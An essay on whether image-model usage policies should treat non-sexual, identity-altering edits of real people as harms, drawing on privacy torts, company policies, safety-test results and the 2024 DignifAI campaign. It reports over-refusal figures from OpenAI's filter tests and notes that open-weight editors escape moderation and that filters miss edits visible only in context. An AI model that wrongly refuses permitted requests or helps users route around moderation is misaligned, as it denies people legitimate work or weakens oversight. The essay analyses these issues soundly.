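# Should image-model usage policies treat non-sexual, identity-altering edits of real people as harms?

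## Usage policies, identity-altering edits and three legal ideas

An image model is an AI system that makes or edits pictures from written instructions. The companies that run these models publish usage policies, which commonly forbid sexualised pictures of real people. But a model can also make non-sexual edits to a real person's picture, such as putting a headscarf on a woman who wears none, darkening a man's skin or adding tears to a calm face. People disagree more about whether usage policies should treat such edits as harms.

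Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself on her own account, standing on a beach in a summer dress. A stranger uploads it to an image editor and asks for the dress to be removed. Someone else uploads it and asks for a high-necked, long-sleeved gown of a sort she would never wear, and for her tattoos to be removed. Both get back a realistic picture of her in a state of dress she did not choose. A rule against nudity or revealing clothing blocks the first edit but allows the second.

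Both requests have real counterparts. In nine days of a wave that began in late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on the social network X, by the conservative estimate in The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Two years earlier, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a woman's picture beside a copy with more clothing on her, and a campaign named DignifAI grew out of that thread, as Kaplan reported in *4chan users launched a misogynistic AI-based campaign* (2024). 404 Media's *‘DignifAI:’ 4chan Is Editing Pictures to Clothe Women* described the practice as the inverse of "nudifying" apps, though its reporters saw no evidence that participants were using AI rather than Photoshop. X responded to the Grok scandal in January 2026 by barring the chatbot's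 account from altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. That rule would still allow the edit that adds a gown.

X's rule is content-based, meaning that it depends on what the picture shows. A person-based rule depends on whether the person pictured consented, whether the picture presents her truthfully and whether somebody is using her likeness for their own purposes. A moderator can apply a nudity rule by looking at the picture alone, but needs facts about the person pictured to apply a person-based rule.

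### How an editor keeps the face

The simplest way to change a dress is inpainting. The user marks the region to change and the model fills in only that region, so the face stays the same. Current instruction-driven editors don't need the marking. The user supplies a photograph and a sentence, and the model generates a new picture meant to follow the sentence and still resemble the photograph. The model does not need prior training on the woman. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, point out that in such a system the likeness comes from the uploaded picture. Users can therefore edit the likeness of a private person who has only one public photograph, and blocking requests that name celebrities does not protect her.

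Developers measure the resemblance with face-recognition software, which turns a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures of the same person should produce embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Some developers use this score in training. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) describes a penalty that grows as the edited face's embedding moves away from the original's, so that the editing model can add a mask or sunglasses without changing the facial structure and proportions.

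Commercial editors preserve a person's identity to varying degrees. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested several of them on about 300 people in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.68 on edits, and its score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits of one picture. The three work for Phota Labs, which sells a product meant to prevent that drift, so they have a reason to emphasise it. They also note that local changes, such as to hair or accessories, keep most of the facial structure, whereas a new expression requires the model to change the features that make a face recognisable. If clothing behaves like accessories, the gown is among the easiest edits to make convincing, and false tears are harder.

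Editing models also make changes that users didn't request. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that follows its instruction but also beautifies the person.

### Where a provider can step in

The usage policy is the earliest point of control, and the weakest unless something enforces it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes several safeguards. A language model checks the request and can refuse it before an image is generated. A separate safety model checks the uploaded photograph and prompt together, then the finished image, and can block at either stage. Images that pass carry provenance data and an invisible watermark. OpenAI also suspends accounts for continuing misuse, a step it describes in connection with biological threats.

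These controls differ in how much they could reveal about our two edits. A check on the finished picture alone finds nothing wrong with a woman in a gown. A check on the photograph and prompt together could reveal more, because a safety model could detect that the request changes how a real-looking person dresses or how dark her skin is. Neither check can establish whether she agreed, and the person uploading the photograph may be the woman herself, trying on a gown. A watermark shows viewers that the picture is synthetic, if they or their software look for it, but it doesn't address whether she gave permission.

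OpenAI's published tests give separate results for sexual, hateful and violent material, but they group fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in an "other" category with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get round the safeguards. An outsider cannot tell from the combined figure how often an edit like the gown gets through, or whether OpenAI would count it as a violation. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts use of its tools at 4 billion images a week. None of these rules or safeguards binds someone who runs a downloadable model at home, and the DignifAI threads directed people to one such model, Stable Diffusion.

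### Five kinds of identity-altering edit

An identity-altering edit is a realistic change to a real person's picture that alters who they seem to be. The person must be identifiable, roughly in the sense of Bariach and colleagues, who define a likeness as a depiction that identifies someone well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it really shows them. Cartoons and obvious collages are excluded because they aren't realistic. Brighter light or a tidier background doesn't count because it doesn't change who the person seems to be. Motive is not part of the definition, though it may well matter to a rule.

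Dress edits change what someone wears or how much of them shows. The gown is a modesty edit, which covers a person up or makes them look more traditional. Removing a woman's hijab is a dress edit in the other direction. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women* (2026) found that edits removing or adding a hijab were not always sexually explicit. Ethnicity edits change skin, features or apparent nationality, such as by darkening a protester's skin or presenting a student as a citizen of another country. Emotion edits make a person appear to have feelings they did not show, such as by adding tears at an arrest or a grin at a funeral.

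Edits of belief or allegiance make a person appear to hold a faith or support a party or cause. Bariach and colleagues cite a doctored picture of the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi in a hijab, which circulated amid tension between Buddhists and Muslims. Way-of-life edits make a person appear to have lived a different life. The commentator Ian Miles Cheong posted a picture of an adult content creator beside a version in which she was slimmer, wearing more clothing and surrounded by children, with a caption about what she might have been if a strong father had raised her.

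The kinds of identity-altering edit overlap. Adding a hijab to a picture of Aung San Suu Kyi changes her clothing and her apparent religion, and it also makes a political accusation. Filters have trouble with such edits because, while nudity is visible in the picture itself, a viewer needs some knowledge of Burmese politics to understand how the headscarf was meant to harm her.

### False light, appropriation and personality

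American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), the private American Law Institute's summary of court-made law on civil wrongs, or torts. It is not binding by itself, but many courts have adopted its wording.

Under § 652E, a person commits false light by giving publicity to something that places another person before the public in a false light, if the false light would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the publisher knew of or recklessly disregarded the falsity. Damage to reputation is not required. Smolla (2022), in *Ethical Complexities in Defamation and False Light Claims*, regards protection without such damage as the whole reason for the tort. He quotes the Institute's commentary, which protects people from appearing in public "otherwise than as he is" and extends to false "characteristics, conduct or beliefs". The commentary gives the example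 of a pilot who lands a crippled airliner. A broadcaster dramatises the flight mostly accurately, but adds scenes it knows to be false in which the pilot prays and reassures the passengers. A jury may find these scenes highly offensive even though they don't discredit him. California's standard jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1802. False Light* (2025), has jurors consider a reasonable person in the claimant's position, which allows them to take into account what a headscarf would mean to this particular woman.

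The tort's limits matter as much. Some states reject it altogether. A picture that stays on its maker's phone has not been publicized, and one posted next to the original, as in the first DignifAI thread, may not deceive anyone.

Appropriation, § 652C, requires neither falsity nor offence. A person commits it by taking another's name or likeness for their own use or benefit. The Digital Media Law Project illustrates it with a 2007 case in which Alison Chang's parents sued Virgin Mobile Australia for using a photograph of her from Flickr in an advertising campaign. The photographer's licence allowed commercial use, but that settled only the copyright question. The commentary reproduced in SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity* describes the protected interest as exclusive use of one's own identity. The benefit need not be money, though some state statutes limit liability to commercial uses.

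The right of publicity is the commercial version of the same idea, a person's right to control how others trade on their identity. About half of the American states recognise it. California's Civil Code, for example, covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising. Courts have applied the right to more than faces. Post and Rothman list a singer whose voice an advertiser had imitated and a claimant whom a robot merely brought to mind. Even so, the right would rarely cover the gown edit, because the person mocking the woman is selling nothing.

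The right of personality, in German and related law, is a general right that includes control over one's own image. A claim does not require a sale, and does not always require a falsehood. Bariach and colleagues trace the wider family of such rights to a French ruling of 1858, when a court ordered the seizure of unauthorised pictures of a famous actress on her deathbed, which may have shown her accurately. German courts have since had to rule on a subtly altered image of a manager's face. Because the right is so broad, courts weigh it against freedom of expression, and the outcome is harder to predict than when a claim has a set list of elements to prove.

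### Harm and wrong

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is a breach of what they are owed. A baker who opens across the street from a rival and takes half of the rival's customers harms the rival without wronging anyone. Someone who reads a friend's diary and puts it back unnoticed wrongs the friend, even if the friend's life goes on as before.

If the gown picture spreads and the woman loses sleep or work over it, she has been harmed in the ordinary sense. If the man who made it keeps it to himself, it is hard to name anything in her life that has gone worse. That leaves her authority interest, which is her interest in deciding who may do what with her likeness, whether or not harm follows. Bariach and colleagues place most likeness harms at distribution, but make an exception for some sexual images, where the making alone violates the person. Anyone who accepts that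 exception needs to explain why a nude kept private counts as a harm and a gown picture kept private does not. The special standing of sexual privacy may be a good reason, but it has to be argued for.

The law does not clearly separate harms from wrongs either. The Restatement's general section makes an invader of privacy liable for "the resulting harm to the interests of the other". If exclusive use of one's identity is among those interests, then every unauthorised use sets them back, and there is almost no difference between harm and wrong. A provider whose policy is a list of harms could leave out an edit that is only a wrong, stretch "harm" to cover it, or add a rule explicitly based on consent.

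### Yes and no

Those who answer yes can argue that using AI to undress a woman in a photo is wrong partly because someone else decides how she appears. Nic Coppage, a social worker interviewed by Yahoo News for *Anonymous group uses AI to add 'modest' clothing to women in photos*, said that DignifAI's edits also take away a woman's power to decide how much of her body people see. Darkening her skin or making her appear to belong to a religion goes further. The law has long protected people from false portrayals, even those that don't damage their reputation. The provider receives the photo and the instruction before the edit is made, and is the only party able to prevent it.

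Those who answer no can argue that everything objectionable about the gown lies outside the picture. People alter photographs of one another for costumes, jokes, satire and family albums, and a provider cannot tell whether the person shown is a stranger being mocked or a sister who finds it funny. Checking whose face it is would mean processing biometric data on everyone. The torts have limiting requirements, such as publicity, serious offence and a guilty state of mind, and a provider can verify none of these when it receives a request. Smolla argues that a court that treats being called Black as defamatory lends the state's authority to the stigma. A policy that lists a headscarf or darker skin as an injury could also lend the provider's authority to a stigma.

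## What image-model policies forbid when a real person is shown

In March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model, it stopped refusing requests to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make a person heavier. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company dropped these refusals because they had implied that Asian eyes and heavy bodies were offensive in themselves. Staff had asked whether their discomfort with a request came from personal taste or from possible real-world harm, and had tried to refuse only for harm.

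This objection to a content-based rule is hard to answer, because nothing is wrong with the features the user asked for. It has less force against a person-based rule. Both refused requests concerned "this person", and it matters who that is. Jang's argument applies equally to a user who is curious about her own face and to one who wants to mock a classmate.

OpenAI also changed its treatment of famous people. Its older DALL·E models had technical blocks meant to stop any picture of a public figure. OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it would permit pictures of adult public figures, with the safeguards it already used for uploaded photographs of ordinary people. It hoped to make room for education, history, satire and political speech. Most of the safeguards it listed restricted content, namely violence, hateful imagery, erotic material and instructions for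 crimes.

Two of the rules did depend on the person. OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded photographs of realistic-looking children, and it enforced this with a classifier that estimated age. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier identified 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the images it labeled as such showed something else. A provider can enforce such a rule because age is usually visible in a face, but it cannot tell from a face whether the person consented.

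The other person-based rule was an opt-out. Public figures could tell OpenAI they did not want the model to depict them, without having to show any harm. Jang presented this as a way to avoid having staff judge who was important enough to protect. Like a block on celebrity names, the opt-out does little to protect the woman on the beach. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

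OpenAI conceded in the addendum that its safeguards would miss some abuse, such as users bullying someone "in ways that would only be apparent to the intended recipient". The gown edit fits that description well. The company asked people to report such abuse through its help centre.

### OpenAI's rules on consent

Four months later OpenAI published a much stricter rule. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), its guidance page for users of ChatGPT and the video tool Sora, barred them from editing a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. The rule applied even without deception, nudity or malice. Taken literally, it prevented a user from brightening a wedding photograph without the consent of every guest in it. But according to the same page, the model could often depict public figures from a text prompt. The consent rule did not cover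 a user who typed a request for an image of a named senator in a headscarf, because that user was not editing a photograph. A separate ban on impersonating, harassing or otherwise harming the person depicted still applied.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain a narrower rule. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbids using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This wording also appears in a copy from before that revision, which dealt mainly with training other models, protecting teenagers and high-stakes uses.

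The clause has two conditions, missing consent and possible confusion. OpenAI doesn't define "confuse authenticity", but the phrase most naturally means that viewers might take the picture for a real one. So the clause would cover a realistic gown picture that its maker posts without comment, even if nobody is fooled, because it says "could". If he posts it beside the original or labels it as AI-made, he can argue that it confuses nobody. The clause therefore resembles the tort of false light without the requirement of serious offence.

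OpenAI updated a third text, its *Service terms* (2026), a week before those policies took effect. The terms forbid users to reproduce any person's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights", whether or not the result could confuse anyone. The ban applies to Visual Capabilities, which OpenAI defines as its models' ability to accept images and videos as input, so it fits an uploaded photograph better than a portrait generated from a famous name. Of the legal ideas in the previous section, the right of personality is closest to this ban, though the ban has no exception for satire or news.

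The service terms and the usage policies don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone bound by both must follow the broader service terms, so the usage policies' condition about authenticity has no effect on uploaded photographs. OpenAI presumably included that condition for a reason. A man who puts his sister in a Victorian gown for a surprise birthday card breaks the service terms, but OpenAI can hardly want to suspend him for it. He probably complies with the usage policies, since nobody will mistake the card for a real portrait.

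OpenAI's statements about its newest image models are also broader than its usage policies. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, warned of deepfakes that included "political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people" and said such images violate the usage policies. OpenAI repeated the passage in September for Images 2.5. The usage policies do not mention deepfakes or sensitive imagery. The staff who train and instruct the filters decide whether a headscarf added to someone's photo is "sensitive".

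### Sora's consent check

OpenAI came closest to a working consent rule in its video product. When it launched the Sora 2 model in 2025, it restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, but it relaxed this restriction in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people shown had consented. An unverified attestation won't stop a user who lies, but it makes every user think about consent for a moment and gives the company a clear ground for closing an account. OpenAI also applied stricter filters to videos made from such photographs than to other videos.

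Sora also had a feature called characters, earlier known as cameos, that let people record their own face and voice, decide who could use them, and withdraw permission at any time. They could see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. An optional setting limited major changes to their appearance, kept them out of embarrassing situations and held their identity "broadly consistent".

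That setting is the closest OpenAI has come to a rule on identity-altering edits. It applied regardless of nudity or deception, and the person depicted chose whether to switch it on. A woman who did not want strangers to put her in a gown could have switched it on without having to argue that a gown is harmful. But it protected only people who had enrolled, and OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, about a month after describing the setting. The service terms of November 2026 still mention Sora cameos.

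Before that, OpenAI had handled at least one objection to Sora as an individual case. In October 2025 it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. because users were making what it called "disrespectful depictions" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The usage policies do not list disrespect to a dead person as a ground for forbidding content, so OpenAI evidently found some depictions of real people unacceptable for reasons it had not written down.

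### Google, Meta and open-weight models

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse and "the insulting of others". Applied literally, the last phrase would cover most political cartoons. The policy also forbids impersonating a living or dead individual "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". This rule applies only if the user both hides that the picture is fake and intends to mislead, so it does not cover a picture labeled "AI".

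Neither clause mentions consent, but a Google help page about enforcing the policy does. Its examples of content that violates privacy include non-consensual intimate imagery and the use of someone's image without their consent. Google, like OpenAI, has put its broadest consent rule in a secondary document.

Google also lets people file a complaint if they find that another user of its Gemini app has generated or altered their likeness without explicit consent, even if the edit isn't sexual. Complainants must be adults with a personal account, in a region where Google can verify them by selfie. Unlike a filter, this process doesn't require Google to guess whose face is in the picture or whether they agreed, because the person comes forward and proves that the face is theirs. But people can complain only about pictures they have seen, and someone who makes a gown picture has little reason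 to show it to the woman in it.

Meta tried the opposite default in July 2026, when it released an image model, Muse Image, with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people depicted, and that account holders who objected had to opt out. Common Dreams reported that the opt-out setting was under a tab called "Sharing and reuse", with separate switches for posts and short videos. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta replied that the tool had built-in protections.

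Meta withdrew its AI image feature within days. Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed* attributes the anger mainly to the automatic enrolment of every public account. An opt-out also assumes that people can choose whether to be public. A participant in a discussion published by Lawfare pointed out that some people now have to open their accounts to officials for immigration or border checks. Cato Institute's *Meta’s AI Image Tool Pullback* takes the libertarian view that the episode shows the market correcting such tools without government help. Much of the public objected to the use of their faces before anyone had to show that a particular picture was sexual or false.

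Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues point out in *VETO* (2026) that someone who downloads and runs an open-weight editor, such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, avoids both moderation and watermarking.

The table groups the clauses that might apply to the gown edit by what triggers them. X's January 2026 rule on revealing clothing would have a sexual trigger.

| Source | Conduct the provider forbids | Trigger | Does it reach the gown edit? |
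|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, service terms | Reproducing a person's likeness without express consent | Missing consent | Yes, even if nobody else sees the picture |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Using a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | Missing consent and deception | Only if viewers could take it for real |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation | Harassment; damage to reputation | If someone uses it to torment her |
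| OpenAI, usage policies | Deceit, fraud, impersonation | Deception or impersonation | If someone passes it off as genuine |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Non-consensual intimate content | Sexual content and missing consent | No |
| Google, prohibited use policy | Harassment, bullying, insulting others | Harassment | If the user mocks her with it |
| Google, prohibited use policy | Undisclosed impersonation in order to deceive | Impersonation and deception | Not if the user labels it |
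| Google, enforcement help page | Using someone's image without consent | Missing consent | Yes, on its face |
| Meta, Instagram feature, as Axios described it | Depicting someone who has opted out | The person's objection | Only if she had found the setting |

OpenAI's usage policies also forbid shaming or stigmatising the body type or appearance of minors. A user who makes a fifteen-year-old look heavier to humiliate him breaks this rule, even though the picture is not sexual and perhaps not deceptive. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for adults, so the same edit of an adult is forbidden only if it counts as harassment.

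### What the safety tests measure

A policy clause affects the images users receive only if the filters enforce it, so the companies' tests matter as much as the wording of their policies. In September 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce violating images. With the larger of two models, violating images reached the user on 1.69% of the prompts about abuse and 1.64% of those in the mixed "other" category, which includes fabricated depictions of real people.

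If the automated grader does not flag a modesty edit, such as a completed picture of a person in a gown, the edit counts as safe and improves the score. Roughly three quarters of the prompts in both categories were counted as safe, and many of them no doubt produced harmless pictures.

Academic researchers have given more weight to the person shown. Grebe and colleagues argue that "even harmless instructions can become harmful when applied to a particular person", and that consent to editing therefore concerns individual images rather than forbidden subjects. Their method, VETO, lets someone protect a photograph before posting it. Editors like FLUX.2 build a new picture by repeatedly looking up details in the uploaded one, a process called attention. VETO adds faint noise designed to spread that attention so widely that the editor can't pick out the details it needs, such as those of the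 face.

VetoBench tests image editors on 300 tasks, with 100 each for general editing, defamation and graphic violence. Half the tasks change something within the original scene, and the other half move the person into a new one. One illustration uses pictures of a professor and another person to fabricate a romantic scene in a nightclub. For each task, an AI judge and human raters assessed whether the editor had carried out the instruction convincingly while keeping the person recognisable.

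By the human ratings, FLUX.2 succeeded on 89% of the tasks of both types without protection. With VETO, the rate fell to 0.7% for edits within the scene and 7% for new scenes. On a smaller editor, FIBO-Edit, the rates with VETO were 13% and 17%. The protection weakens when a platform processes the photograph. After the researchers compressed and resized the pictures, roughly as social networks do, even a version of VETO hardened against such processing let edits through at 55% of the unprotected rate.

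The experiment measures whether noise can stop an edit, not whether a provider's policy would block one, since the researchers ran both editors without moderation. The defamation tasks come closest to identity-altering edits, but defamation concerns damage to reputation, and showing someone in a modest gown does not damage their reputation in the ordinary sense.

The benchmark also cannot test whether an edit is false or unwelcome, because all the people in it are invented. Grebe and colleagues generated them with Google's image model for ethical reasons. An invented woman has no usual way of dressing, no faith that a headscarf could misrepresent, and no ability to give or refuse consent. Her picture can only show whether an edit kept her face. A benchmark for person-based rules would need volunteers who say which edits of themselves they accept, or invented people with written biographies.

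Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the other benchmark, in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, to test whether AI models that filter images can follow a policy they have not seen before. They made 62 pairs by taking unsafe images from an existing test set and using Google's image editor to make a harmless version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Google's Gemini then wrote five policies, from very permissive to extremely strict, and people labelled every picture as safe or unsafe under each.

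The "inauthentic representation" category forbids using technology fraudulently to deceive others about identity or authenticity, for malicious purposes such as theft or defamation. Its examples are an unlabelled video of a chief executive announcing a false market crash, and a profile that uses a real person's photographs to ask their contacts for money. A gown picture fits neither example, although the category's name might suggest that it covers false portraits. The category belongs to the most permissive policy. Labellers marked none of the pictures as unsafe under that policy, so the benchmark never tests whether a model can detect a violation of it.

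The middle policy comes closer to forbidding identity-altering edits. It bars altered images of a person shared with malicious intent, such as a face placed on a compromising photograph. It also bars false endorsements and memes that humiliate a private individual. Under the strictest policy, a picture of a woman is safe only if her clothes cover her from neck to ankle, so an edit that covers her up would make a violating picture compliant. A filter that checks only content can't detect that she might object to the edit.

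Piao and colleagues tested models on five policies and averaged the results. They used accuracy for the most permissive policy and F1 for the other four. F1 combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their best model scored 49 overall and 36 on the middle policy. A model trained in the conventional way on the most permissive policy labeled everything safe and scored 0 on the other four. These were small open models, and the larger ones that companies use as monitors may well follow instructions better. Still, adding a sentence about modesty edits to a policy would not by itself make a filter apply it. Piao and colleagues also gave their models only the finished picture, which does not show that a dress has been changed.

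### Do the harassment and deception clauses suffice?

One argument against a new rule is that most edits of this kind that cause outrage are either lies or attacks. The doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi in a hijab was a lie with a political purpose. If a user darkens a protester's skin in a photograph and posts it as genuine, the picture could confuse authenticity, and the OpenAI clause applies. If a group of men repeatedly sends a woman edited pictures of herself in gowns, they are harassing her, whatever she is wearing in the pictures. Clauses about conduct also avoid the problem that Jang described, since a provider can enforce them without treating headscarves or dark skin as injuries, and they still allow costumes, satire and birthday cards.

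That argument is sound for edits that someone publishes to deceive or torment, but it fails when the maker openly admits the edit. A man who posts the woman's photograph beside the covered-up version, with a remark about how much better she looks, has disclosed the edit. He is not impersonating her under the Google policy, and he can fairly argue that he has confused nobody under the OpenAI one. That leaves harassment, and the clauses don't settle whether a single picture with a condescending caption is enough, so two moderators could reasonably disagree.

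Harassment is also hard to detect while the provider can still prevent it, because the caption, the audience and any earlier messages come after the edit or outside it. A company could make its filters stricter, but they would probably also refuse more permitted requests. In its 2025 tests on violent, abusive and hateful images, OpenAI measured its system with and without the chat model's ability to refuse requests. On 1,266 examples from human testers, letting the model refuse cut the share of unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8%, but raised the share of permitted requests that the system wrongly refused from 8.3% to 20.5%. The tradeoff would probably be worse for an edit that adds a gown, which is a less clear sign of abuse than blood or a slur.

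The clauses on missing consent cover edits that are openly disclosed, and even edits that nobody else sees. But they also cover a birthday card that shows someone without their consent, and neither OpenAI nor Google appears to enforce them as written. A rule that so many ordinary users break every day doesn't help moderators decide which cases to act on.

The history of the rules on sexual images offers a middle option. When Google rewrote its policy to name non-consensual intimate imagery, it stated in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the change added no new prohibition. By its account, the general clauses already covered such images, and it named them to give users clear examples of unacceptable conduct. Google could likewise list modesty edits made to shame someone as an example of harassment. This would forbid nothing that the policy now permits, but it would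 show moderators and the people who train the filters what to look for. It would not cover edits that someone makes without malice and keeps private, which only a rule about consent can cover.

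## DignifAI: adding clothes to women's photographs, 2024

In January 2024 sexual AI fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, and by some accounts they had started on 4chan. On 30 January a user of 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where far-right politics and hate speech are common, proposed using AI to cover women up in photographs and remove their tattoos and piercings. The user reasoned that this would enrage women, as AI pornography already did. Other users took up the idea and chose the name DignifAI by vote, according to Kaplan, who followed the campaign for Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media.

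A manifesto followed on 31 January. Know Your Meme's *What Is DignifAI?* (2024) reproduces its text, in which the writer vowed to lengthen women's skirts, wage "unrelenting psychological warfare" and show the women "the lives they will never have". The writer expected opponents to struggle for an answer because the campaign would draw on existing anger about AI pornography. The user who started the first thread had similarly compared the idea to an earlier 4chan campaign around the slogan "It's OK to be white". The people who spread that slogan hoped that anyone who attacked it would look unreasonable, because it sounded innocent. Adding a sweater to a photograph can also seem innocent and make critics look unreasonable.

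An account named DignifAI opened on X the same day. Yalcinkaya (2024) reported in *How 4chan users are using AI to 'dignify' your thirst traps* that the account replied to women's pictures with more modest versions, and that one post gained more than 4,400 retweets and 22,000 likes within hours. On 2 February Jack Posobiec, a far-right influencer known for promoting the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, told his followers on X that 4chan had launched an AI tool to put clothes back on women. Thousands of people reposted him. Paul Joseph Watson of the conspiracy site Infowars praised the campaign on YouTube that day, and Ian Miles Cheong posted his picture of the adult content creator surrounded by children, which drew millions of views.

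By 8 February Kaplan had found more than 1,200 posts on the 4chan board that used the campaign's name, and nearly 100 threads devoted to it. We can't tell from these counts how many women were pictured, though one participant claimed to have a file of over 1,000 edited images. The X account had more than 30,000 followers by then. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) reports that it passed 50,000 later in 2024.

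### What the edits changed

From the beginning, the plan on 4chan was to change the women's apparent way of life as well as their clothes. Yahoo News quoted a post titled "Operation/TradAI", named after "trad", internet slang for a traditional way of life in which a wife keeps house and looks after her husband and children. Participants were to add loose sweaters, or dresses that covered the shoulders, chest, back and knees, and to show the women in a "feminine and wholesome role", such as gardening, cleaning or caring for someone.

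Besides adding clothes, participants removed make-up, changed hairstyles, replaced glasses of alcohol with vases and inserted children, according to nss magazine's *The artificial intelligence that dresses women*. The magazine also noticed a tendency to lighten skin and to remove braids and grills (decorative metal tooth covers). It gives no count, so these changes may have been rare. But braids don't expose the body, so a wish for modesty cannot explain removing them. An editor who removes a Black woman's braids is changing her apparent ethnicity or culture in the name of covering her up.

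There is little academic work on the campaign. Wallenborn, in *(Un)dressed*, a short essay on AI and gender politics, observes that the supposedly dignifying edits often enlarged women's breasts and cleavage. She gives no counts, and "often" may rest on a handful of pictures. If she is right, some of the edits were sexual, although a nudity filter would probably pass an image of a woman in a closed sweater even if the edit had enlarged her breasts.

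The X account also edited photographs of men. It put Elon Musk in a suit in a much-mocked photograph of him bare-chested on a boat, and removed the singer Post Malone's face tattoos. After the Grammy Awards, it gave Miley Cyrus a new outfit and Doja Cat clear skin. PetaPixel's *An AI Image App That Puts Clothes on Nude Women* (2024) describes these edits and a campaign website with instructions for setting up Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, on one's own computer.

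It is unclear how many people followed those instructions, since 404 Media's *DignifAI* raised the possibility that participants were using Photoshop. Stable Diffusion's terms prohibited "illegal, harmful, or unauthorized purposes", which leaves open whether adding a modest dress to a photograph is harmful. By October 2024 there was also an app called DignifAI with its own Instagram account, according to Amoakuh's *Misogynists are using AI to both sexualise tradwives and turn normal women* (2024). An app's operator can receive each photograph and refuse to edit it, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do, but an operator whose product exists to make modesty edits has no reason to refuse.

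### Naming the women

Participants mostly picked women who had posted alluring pictures of themselves. Some were famous, others made adult content for a living, and others were neither. 4chan users told one another to include the woman's name in each post so that others could tag her. In *Tell Meta, TikTok, and X*, the petition group UltraViolet described instructions to share the women's social media handles as well.

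DignifAI differs from the case of a man who makes a gown picture and keeps it on his phone, because its organisers wanted each woman to see the edit and strangers to join in. Andrew G. Thomas, a Swansea University psychologist who studies men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, saw a wish for revenge in the campaign. He told Yahoo News that such men feel hurt by women's provocative photographs and want to hurt the women back. That is one expert's reading of anonymous strangers, but it agrees with the manifesto.

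### Did anyone take the pictures for real?

Participants were usually open about the editing. The first thread showed the two versions together. The X account posted its edits in replies beneath the women's own photographs, so a reader saw the original first. Cheong credited AI in the caption with imagining the second picture. The message that a woman ought to be ashamed of herself also depended on the comparison, because the edited version alone would have shown only a woman in an ordinary dress.

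This openness had gaps, since some of the account's posts had no caption beyond the hashtag. A person who didn't know what DignifAI was and saw Miley Cyrus's replacement outfit without the original could have believed that she wore it to the Grammys. Copies also lose their captions as people save and repost them. Still, Kaplan traced the campaign through 4chan, X, YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram and describes nobody passing an edit off as genuine, so it is fair to say that the campaign as a whole was open about its edits.

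However, even a disclosed edit can leave a false impression. Viewers could see that the children in Cheong's picture were invented, but his caption about strong fathers also implied something about the woman's actual father and upbringing that they could not check. She rebuked Cheong on X and spoke to NBC News and Rolling Stone. Someone in her position can object to a falsehood even if nobody mistakes the picture for a photograph.

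### A force for good, a joke or an attack

Many women saw the edits as an attempt at control. Yalcinkaya quoted one who said that men were using AI to undress women who dressed modestly and to dress women who did not, so no choice of clothing satisfied them. Katherine Fidler of the British newspaper Metro wrote of a "need to control women's bodies". Kat Tenbarge, a technology reporter at NBC News, told Yahoo News that the targets seemed to be women who controlled their own image, and that the edits were meant to humiliate them for their choices.

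UltraViolet's petition asked Meta, TikTok and X to ban DignifAI content and to stop promoting and profiting from it. It objected to shaming and harassment, and to the manipulation of women's images without their consent. A platform that accepted only the first objection would remove hostile posts but could leave up a friendly edit of the same woman, which the second objection would also require it to remove. The petition also asked for a ban on a hashtag, which users can quickly abandon.

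Watson called the campaign "a force for good", and the right-wing site Revolver News presented it as a way of purifying the internet. Some conservatives disagreed. Kay Smythe, writing in the right-leaning Daily Caller, called the campaign pathetic and doubted that shaming confident women would restore anyone's dignity.

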